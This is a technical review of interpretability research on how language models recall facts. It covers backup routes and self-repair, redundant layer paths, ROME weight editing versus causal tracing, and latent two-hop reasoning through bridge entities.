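A language model can have several routes to the same answer and use only some of them in a normal run. Restored runs are still damaged, so the model may reach the answer in them by a route it would not otherwise use. This makes it risky to count retrieval steps by counting peaks.

Suppose a model normally copies "Seattle" from "le" to "is" in layer 8, and from there to the end of the prompt. Restoring the clean state at "le" after layer 15 is too late to repair this route. But if a later attention head reads the city directly from "le" when other positions lack it, the model still recovers the answer. The effect at layer 15 in the profile then depends on a head that contributed nothing in the clean run.

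Profiles of module outputs miss a backup that was idle in the clean run, because its stored output doesn't contain the answer and restoring it changes nothing. A single peak therefore doesn't rule out a second lookup. Two peaks show that both modules wrote something useful in the clean run, but not that both were necessary.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, recalls facts when one layer's output is disrupted. On 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the final token with the same layer's output from other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance: how much its original output adds directly to the score of the model's top prediction, and how far that score falls when that output is replaced.

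For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should be at least as large, because later layers also lose whatever they took from the replaced layer. In one example, attention in layer 20 contributed more after attention in layer 18 was replaced. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top prediction, also lowered it less when attention no longer supported that prediction.

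In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss. A layer that adds 1.0 to the answer's score would then appear to add only 0.3. So if disrupting one peak changes little, that doesn't show the peak is unimportant. But these measurements all come from the final token, so they are evidence of spare capacity for extracting and reading out the answer, not of a second lookup at the subject.

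Some apparent repair doesn't involve another route. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. The repair was partial, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalisation, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size before the model computes its scores. A head whose output aligns with the rest of this vector makes it longer. Without the head, the vector is shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

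They could isolate this effect in Pythia-160M because only normalisation comes after the heads in its last layer. Setting one of those heads to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though the head had supported that token. An experimenter can exclude this cause by holding the normalisation factor at its clean value.

A backup route can also go unnoticed until the main route fails. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do most of the copying of "Mary" in sentences like the one about John and Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

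Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant component. Their method removes each component once with the main heads present and once without them, then ranks components by how much larger the effect is without the main heads. It separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads and not to damage in general.

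### Backup or constant opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating component is already active and normally counteracts the signal, and that this opposition disappears when the signal does. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that switches on when another fails.

They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured what a later component, r, contributed:

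E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they favour neither verdict, and at −1 they have the values they would take for the opposite statement. The slope γ_r measures how the later component responds to these neurons, with a negative slope meaning that it counteracts them, and own_r is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on them. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of them negative, and lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others fairly well. These roughly linear responses differ from what we would expect if a component switched on only after a failure, in which case its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

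The result may not carry over to factual recall, because the evidence comes from true-or-false judgements and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also tested the attention heads in GPT-2 small that handle the John and Mary task, and seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule. A head with slight but constant opposition would look almost inactive in the intact model, so the two accounts may partly describe the same heads. Damaging the early signal by varying amounts, instead of all at once, would distinguish the two accounts.

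Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. When they removed the previous layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as that contribution.

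If this also happens in a corrupted run, restoring one MLP output may cause the next layer to cancel part of it, which would lower the single-layer effect. A window that covers both layers would restore the correction along with the original output. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so window results from GPT-2 XL may not predict those in Llama or Qwen well.

### Testing two peaks for redundancy

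Gong and colleagues' comparison for attention heads also works for two peaks in an MLP profile. The experimenter disrupts the late MLPs in a clean run, then again in a run where the early MLPs are already disrupted. The table shows three idealised cases, with each effect given as a share of the score lost when both peaks are disrupted.

| Relation between the peaks | Effect of disrupting the late peak | Effect when the early peak is already disrupted |
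|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 1.0 | 0 |
| Each adds half of the score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1.0 |

The experimenter should measure scores instead of probabilities. In the last case, recording what the late MLPs write before and after the early disruption also helps. If their output stays the same, both routes were already active before the disruption. If they begin to write the answer only after the disruption, they served as a backup. The test cannot show whether either peak is a lookup, since two ways of moving the same information can be redundant too.

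### The layers that a fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for redundancy at the subject by asking which layers have to process the subject's name before the model can give the answer. In their example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the answer is "German".

They first found the layer after which the name needs no more processing. To do this, they took the state of the name's tokens after some layer and used it in place of the states at all higher layers, which they call locking. The sufficient layer is the earliest layer at which the model still outputs "German" after locking, which is layer 9 in their illustration.

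They then searched for layers that the name could skip:

1. They ran the same prompt with another name of the same type and length, such as "Bill Gates", for which the answer is "English", and stored the states at the name.
2. They fed Merkel's embedding directly into a later layer and gave the skipped layers the states for Gates. Anything that other tokens read from the skipped layers then pointed to "English".
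3. They kept the longest jump after which the model still answered "German".
4. They repeated the search from the output of that layer until they reached a sufficient state.

In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 fails but jumping to layer 4 works. The next successful jump goes to layer 8. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the longest jump available each time instead of trying every combination of layers.

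Hochman and colleagues also repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the sufficient layer, and often found a second path. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model, all with one-token answers that the model predicted correctly.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Sufficient layer, mean | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the primary path, mean | 5.91 | 7.97 |
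| Primary paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last layer of the alternative path, mean | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the alternative path, mean | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Path lengths include the embedding, so the name passes through an average of about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer retrieves a fact and that the necessary layers are often not adjacent. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two-thirds of the primary paths run through consecutive layers.

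The need for five layers doesn't establish that there are five retrieval steps. A state can also be sufficient without containing the answer. Locking applies only to the tokens of the name, so the MLPs and attention heads at the end of the prompt can still turn a description of Merkel into "German". The results show that the necessary work at the name ends in the early layers, but the lookup could happen in later layers and at other tokens.

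The sufficient state is also not always enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues kept it in the later layers but gave all the earlier layers the states for the other name, LLaMA lost the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Other tokens had probably received useful information from the name before the sufficient layer. In a further test, about half of LLaMA's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's needed at least one layer to send correct information from the name to later tokens, not just to transform the name's own state. A profile that follows only the last subject token would miss some of this.

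### When the intervention moves the route

The alternative paths are longer and deeper than the primary ones, but the search procedure favours that result. The search for a primary path must stop at the earliest sufficient layer, while the search for an alternative can continue to the end of the network and always takes the longest jump available. The results are therefore better evidence that alternative paths exist than of how deep they typically are.

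Hochman and colleagues tested how much the conflicting name affects the paths. They repeated the search but gave the skipped layers the most recent state from the path instead of the states for "Bill Gates". The alternative paths stayed roughly the same length, 8.99 in LLaMA and 10.69 in Qwen, but ended later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting signal forces the model to compute the answer earlier to override it. The primary paths hardly changed, though the search had fixed their upper limit in advance.

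If the amount of conflicting information can move an alternative route by several layers, the corruption can influence where peaks appear in a causal trace, including a second peak. A swapped subject supplies a specific competing answer, whereas a constant vector or a mask may not. A late peak that moves when the corruption changes could still be real, but its position would not be a fixed property of how the model recalls the fact.

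In about a third of prompts, joining the early part of the primary path to the late part of the alternative path still produced the correct answer, so different sets of layers can do equivalent work. Since a greedy search misses many combinations, Hochman and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on redundancy.

Their most important caveat is that the model may not use the alternative paths in normal runs, since these paths could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". An intervention shows what the layers can do with an unusual input, which is weaker evidence than seeing them do it in a normal run. The test with two disrupted peaks would help here too. If disrupting the deeper layers alone never changes the answer or its score, the model probably doesn't need them in a normal run.

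### The ROME edit

Editing a model's weights seems to offer an independent check on causal tracing. If the MLPs at a peak store a fact, rewriting their weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to make such an edit to a single MLP layer.

ROME relies on the key-value view of MLPs. It treats the inner vector that W_out multiplies, k, as the key and the MLP's output as the value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Portland, the experimenter records the key k* at the last subject token. An optimisation then finds a value v* that makes "Portland" likely when the MLP writes it there. The edit changes the matrix so that this key produces this value:

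W_new = W_out + (v* − W_out k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary over a large body of text, and it limits the change for other keys. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

A good edit also has to work when the prompt is reworded and leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. ROME did well by these standards when Meng and colleagues applied it in the region that causal tracing had identified, which strengthened the impression that the model stores facts there. They also compared edits at different layers and found that the average results broadly agreed with the average trace. But agreement between averages doesn't show that the best layer for editing a particular fact is the layer where that fact's profile peaks.

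### Editing away from the peak

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun compared causal tracing with weight editing fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP outputs in windows of five layers and took the largest effect over all tokens at each layer. They then used ROME to edit nine different layers in separate trials, inserting a false answer such as Sweden for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

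Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest increase possible:

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Tracing did not show where to edit, because facts with a larger effect at a layer did not generally have higher rewrite scores there. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

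The rewrite score alone is a weak test of whether tracing effects predict editing success. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts varied more, but the layer explained only 27.9% of that variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The high rewrite scores therefore can't fully explain why tracing added so little.

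Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit GPT-J. Some of these peaks clustered at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues note in an appendix that part of this clustering comes from the shortened windows at the ends of the network. But editing at layer 6 also worked for facts that peaked far from that layer.

One possible explanation was that the tracing effect was so spread out across layers that any edit would change part of the stored fact. They tested this by repeating the analysis on 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers, but the tracing effect still added almost nothing (92.7% to 92.9%). Results were also similar in GPT-2 XL, with ten-layer windows, and when they used the effect at the last subject token instead of the largest effect over all tokens.

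The mismatch might also have come from the task, because causal tracing recovers a true answer from a noisy subject, whereas ROME inserts a false answer for an intact one. Hase and colleagues therefore used ROME and three other editing methods to try erasing the true answer, strengthening it, reproducing the answer given under noise, and forcing the true answer from a noisy subject. Tracing results explained the most additional variation in rewrite scores in the last task, which most resembles causal tracing, but even there they added at most 3.2 percentage points.

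### Explanations of the mismatch

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing would then show where the model carries information about the fact, while editing would show where a change can control the answer. They don't regard the tracing results as wrong, since tracing correctly pointed to MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They object to using a successful edit as further proof of where the fact is stored.

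Hochman and colleagues instead propose that an edit can succeed by changing any of the transformations the subject's state must go through, whether or not the edited layer holds the knowledge. This would explain why an edit works a few layers away from a lookup. It does not as easily explain why ROME also succeeded as late as layer 25 of GPT-J, since the primary paths in LLaMA and Qwen end, on average, in the first quarter of the network. GPT-J may differ, and Hochman and colleagues did not edit any models, but overriding seems to explain more of the results.

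The two explanations make different predictions. If it matters whether an edit changes a necessary transformation, edits should work better in the layers on a fact's path than in neighbouring layers that the path skips. If overriding is enough, edits of similar size should work about equally well in both sets of layers.

Where an edit is made may still matter for its other properties. Hase and colleagues found that after edits to later layers, the model was generally better at predicting descriptions of the subject, although edits to earlier layers did better on most other measures. Guo, Syed and colleagues found that edits to lookup layers were harder to reverse, which also suggests that two edits with the same immediate result can change the model in different ways. Neither finding shows that a tracing peak is the best place to edit.

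### What an edit at a peak can show

Toy model A illustrates the problem with ROME. Its MLP in layer 2 writes 4 units of "Seattle" at the subject, and its MLP in layer 3 does nothing. Suppose an experimenter edits layer 3 to write 7 units of "Portland" whenever it receives the state for the Space Needle. The model then outputs "Portland", even though layer 3 played no part in recalling the fact and the original lookup still works.

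The edit would also pass the usual checks on reworded prompts and similar subjects. Because of the causal mask, rewording the text after the subject does not change the edited MLP's response to the subject. Other buildings have different keys, so the edit may not affect them. Passing these checks therefore shows that the edited MLP responds specifically to the subject, but not that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

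A successful edit shows that later layers can use what the edited layer writes at that token, but normal recall may not work this way. An edit in a late layer may succeed because some attention head can still read from the subject token, even though attention usually copies the answer from that token in an earlier layer.

An edit at one of two peaks can't show whether the other is a second lookup, because the edit can succeed either way. ROME adjusts the value vector v* until the new answer becomes the most likely output. If the late MLPs independently add "Seattle", the optimisation can make the early layer add enough "Portland" to outweigh them.

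Removing the old information without adding a new answer is more informative. An experimenter could edit the early MLPs so that their output for the Space Needle is their average output over landmarks in many cities, then measure how much the late MLPs add to the score of "Seattle". If the late MLPs add as much as before, they don't depend on the early lookup, though they may be amplifying a city that arrived by another route. If they add more, they are compensating for the lost lookup. If they add nothing, the late peak depends on the early one, but it may be either a second lookup or a later stage of the first.

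## Questions that need two facts as a test case

Edits and blocking tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance how many lookups a single fact needs. The form of some questions suggests the number. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person would identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother's name was Lula. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and calls Stevie Wonder the bridge entity, because he is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. Researchers call each step a hop.

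If causal tracing can reveal distinct retrieval steps, it should do so on questions that need two facts. The intermediate result has a name, the experimenter knows the first token at which the model could have retrieved it, and the experimenter can test each fact with a separate question.

### Answers that bypass the bridge

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model used the bridge. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model might answer "Yoko Ono" because she is a famous spouse, or because the song title suggests her regardless of the relation. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) therefore dropped this question in *Hopping Too Late* for any model that also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

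These filters can't catch a model that has memorised the combined fact from its training data, since the memorised sentence contains every part of the question. Such a model needs only one lookup. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. The models could combine two facts when they had appeared together in training or in the prompt. The paper also warns that this method can underestimate a model's ability, since a model may fail on invented facts only because the set-up differs so much from normal training.

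Models combine facts much more often with some kinds of bridge than with others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 82.6% of questions with a country as the bridge but on only 6.7% of those with a year. A profile averaged over both kinds would mix questions the model can answer in two steps with questions it mostly can't.

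Even within one model, some answers may be retrieved directly, without the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, decoded the residual stream during two-hop recall and found that the bridge sometimes appeared on the way to the answer and sometimes left no trace they could detect. The second pattern was dominant where a constant shift in the embedding space leads from the source to the answer. A decoder can miss a bridge that is present, so this pattern doesn't prove that the model made a single lookup, but it is a good reason not to assume that it made two.

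### Two lookups in a small transformer

The clearest case comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, in which Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on random facts they had generated about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, giving 40,000 basic facts. The model also saw many composed facts of the form "Barack's wife is born in 1964", which omit the bridge entity (Michelle) that links the two basic facts. Each entity and relation was a single token, so a composed question had three tokens, for the first entity, the first relation and the second relation.

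The model reached 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2% by then. With around 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Wang and colleagues then investigated how the model reached its answers on 300 training examples. They call their method causal tracing, but it disrupts a clean run instead of restoring a corrupted one. They swapped one token, recorded a state at that token's position, inserted the state into the clean run, and counted how often the answer changed. They also used the logit lens to find the highest-scoring token for each state.

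After grokking, the state at the first relation in layer 5 favoured the bridge, and disrupting it changed the answer. The state at the second relation in layer 5 still favoured that relation, even after the entity or the first relation was swapped. The last position therefore held the relation before it received the bridge, the same order that Agarwal found for relations and entities in pretrained models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers look up the bridge and layers 5 to 8 look up the answer.

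At the start of grokking, the logit lens could already find the bridge in layer 5, but disrupting that state rarely changed the answer. The model was probably answering from memorised combinations. During grokking, the bridge's influence on the answer grew, and the second relation became more visible at the last position. A state can therefore contain the right intermediate result while the model produces its answer in another way.

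A further test shows that the upper layers do more than amplify an existing answer. In training, 5% of the basic facts appeared only individually, never in combination. When Wang and colleagues tested combinations of these facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps, although layer 5 contained the correct bridge and relation. They explain that the upper layers need their own copy of a fact to use it as the second hop, and training did not encourage storing these facts there. When the first four and last four layers shared their weights, the model slowly learned to answer such questions. This fits toy model B, which performs a second lookup, much better than toy model C, which only amplifies the first.

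### Two lookups in the same layers

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example by identifying the younger of two people. This requires two facts as well, but neither lookup depends on the other. The model retrieved both values in layers 0 to 5, each at its own entity's position, and compared them in layers 5 to 8. It also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training, because both lookups used the same stored copy.

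In the comparison task, the late layers compare the two ages, which is not a retrieval step because it requires no other information about the two people. Counting active layer ranges would give two for both tasks, but the second range contains a lookup only in composition. Both lookups in comparison occur in the first range, and only separate profiles for the two entities could show them.

Later work on trained transformers partly supports this picture. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens and also places the change at layer 5. By that layer, the bridge is probable at the first relation, and after it, the answer becomes more probable at the second relation. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) conflicts with this picture on the early phase of training. In its models, which reuse the same weights in different layers, the route for familiar kinds of question was the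 same before and after grokking. The memorising phase may therefore depend on the architecture.

### Looking for the bridge in pretrained models

Researchers who study a pretrained model don't control which facts appeared together in its training data. Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately in three sizes of LLaMA-2, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of the description. They checked, for example, whether "Stevie" scored higher after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, the matching description produced the higher score for 71% of questions in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% by chance.

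The 71% comes from layer 31, the last layer of the 7B model, where a state can no longer affect other positions. The figure therefore describes what the model might write directly after the song title, not a bridge that the second hop could use. When the researchers changed the relation instead of the song, the result peaked lower, at 63%, in layer 20.

The second-hop test nudged the state in the direction that most increased the bridge's score, then checked whether the output became more like the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in 64% of cases in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, so the second hop was no stronger in larger models. Both tests succeeded in the same case at most 46% of the time in the 7B model, against 25% by chance. This rate was much higher for some types of question, such as between 66% and 82% for those about the anthem of a country identified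 by its president.

The two hops were identified here by the bridge's content at a chosen token and by the effect of strengthening it. This test shows only the direction of the effect. Strengthening the content slightly may help a model use the bridge without showing how much the model's normal answer depends on the bridge.

### Second hops that start too late

Biran and colleagues used a more flexible decoder, Patchscopes, which inserts a state from the question into a second prompt and has the model describe what the state represents. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as decoded. For questions the models answered correctly, they found the bridge at the end of the description in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer at the last token in 71% to 86%. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared.

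| Model | Layers | Bridge at description, correct answers | Bridge at description, wrong answers | Bridge at last token, correct answers | Answer at last token, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
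| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at the description well before the answer appeared at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers resolve the first hop and the later layers the second. The order at the last token is less clear, because in three of the six models the answer appeared there before the bridge on average. However, the averages for the bridge and the answer cover different sets of questions, since the decoder often found only one of them.

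The exact layers where the bridge entity appears are also uncertain, because Patchscopes runs the state through the model's own layers, which contain the facts. A state that represents only "the performer of Imagine" might become "John Lennon" during decoding, so the bridge could seem to appear before the model has retrieved it. A simple decoder without factual knowledge would avoid this problem, but it might miss more.

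Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when the first hop finishes too late, because the remaining layers may not store the second fact. In the table, the bridge appeared later in the failures for four models, but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. They tested the idea more directly with back-patching, which takes a state from a late layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and reruns the rest of the network. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

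That result fits the idea that the earlier layers hold facts the later ones lack. But a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counted as a success if any one pair worked. Some successes could come from the extra processing or from luck. Back-patching states from unrelated questions would show how many successes arise in these ways.

### When the bridge becomes the answer

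Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) point out in *Back Attention* that word order determines which relations a position can attend to. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the position of "Imagine" can attend to both relations, so even the second hop could begin there. They used the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the position of "mother" can attend to "Mozart" but not to "spouse". The state at "mother" is therefore the same as in "Mozart's mother is", whose answer is the bridge, Maria.

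Asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model may say "Denmark", which is the intermediate answer, or bridge. On 568 such two-fact questions about people, Llama 2 7B ranked the correct answer highest in 52.3% of cases and the bridge highest in 42.4%. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports the same kind of error in three small models, which answered nearly all single-fact questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of 20 questions that combined two facts.

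In activation patching, the first relation's position had a larger effect when the model got the answer wrong. Its importance was 1.7% for correct answers and 5.4% for wrong ones in Llama 2 7B, and 5.0% and 18.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. A higher peak there can therefore mean that the model stopped at the first hop.

Yu and colleagues explain this by timing. In the failures, information about the bridge reaches the last token at about layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers add some support for Leopold, the correct answer, but the bridge adds more for Maria. This agrees only partly with Biran and colleagues, because the late layers seem to hold some of the second fact.

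Back attention, a proposed remedy, lets a lower layer attend to states from higher layers and then repeats the forward pass. With back attention trained at layer 6, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. For the Mozart question, it carried information from "mother" in layers 27 to 30 to the last token in layer 6. This suggests that the bridge was present but appeared too late for the model to use. The comparison is with the original models, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

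### Swapping the bridge

A stronger test is to replace the bridge and check whether the answer changes as predicted. *CaKE* (2025) did this at the last token in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the answer changed to match the new bridge more than 80% of the time. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied a similar intervention to a model that reads images. When the model was shown a Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital, it answered "Ottawa, Ontario". Changing the country-related components of its internal state made it answer "Athens, Attica". The intervention left out directions for the final answer's own tokens, which makes it less likely that the experimenters inserted the new answer directly.

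These swaps show that later layers can use a bridge to find an answer, but it is less certain that they normally do so for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops. With two hops, the bridge appeared before the answer, as in earlier work. With four hops in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge appeared at the subject at layer 5.6.

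Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts at once in the early layers and select among them later. The wording of a question might also favour a common answer, such as a large country, before the model has followed the chain of facts. Because Patchscopes can look up facts during decoding, a gap of about one layer is weak evidence of the order in which the model recalls them. The result is still evidence against the assumption that every extra fact adds a step in a later layer.

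### What a single-fact profile lacks

None of these studies identified two lookups by counting peaks. In the small transformer that learned to compose facts, the important states were at an earlier token in the lower layers and at the last token in the upper layers. Meng and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern for single facts in GPT-2 XL and interpreted it as one lookup and one transfer, so the pattern is compatible with either one or two lookups. Wang and colleagues could argue for two because they knew what the first lookup should produce, found that result at the expected position, and showed that the second lookup failed when the upper layers lacked the fact it needed.

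A question about the Space Needle specifies no such intermediate result. Yu and colleagues come closest to proposing one for single facts. For "Mozart's mother is", they argue that the lower layers add features of Mozart that include both "Maria" and "Leopold", and that deeper layers at the later tokens combine these features with "mother". The gap between the two names' scores stayed small at "Mozart" and grew at the later tokens from about layer 19 or 20. The deeper layers only select "Maria" if the early features already include it, but they perform a second lookup if those features merely identify Mozart's family. The gap at "Mozart" would be small in both cases, because the causal mask blocks access to the later word "mother" from that position.

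Someone who suspects that two peaks in a single-fact profile reflect two lookups has to name a possible intermediate. For the Space Needle, it might be the 1962 World's Fair. The experimenter would have to decode the fair between the two peaks, then replace it with the 1967 fair, without inserting the name of a city, and see whether the answer changes from Seattle to Montreal. The replacement is necessary because a subject's state contains many properties that the model may not use.

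Two-hop questions can also serve as a control for the tracing method. The experimenter traces "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in the same model with the same settings, using only questions that pass the shortcut filters and whose answers change when the bridge is swapped. If the two-hop profiles have no additional peak at any position, the method can't count lookups in that model, and a single peak for an ordinary fact is little evidence of how many lookups occurred. If there is an additional peak, its position and module show what a second lookup can look like in that model, although an amplifier could still produce the same curve.
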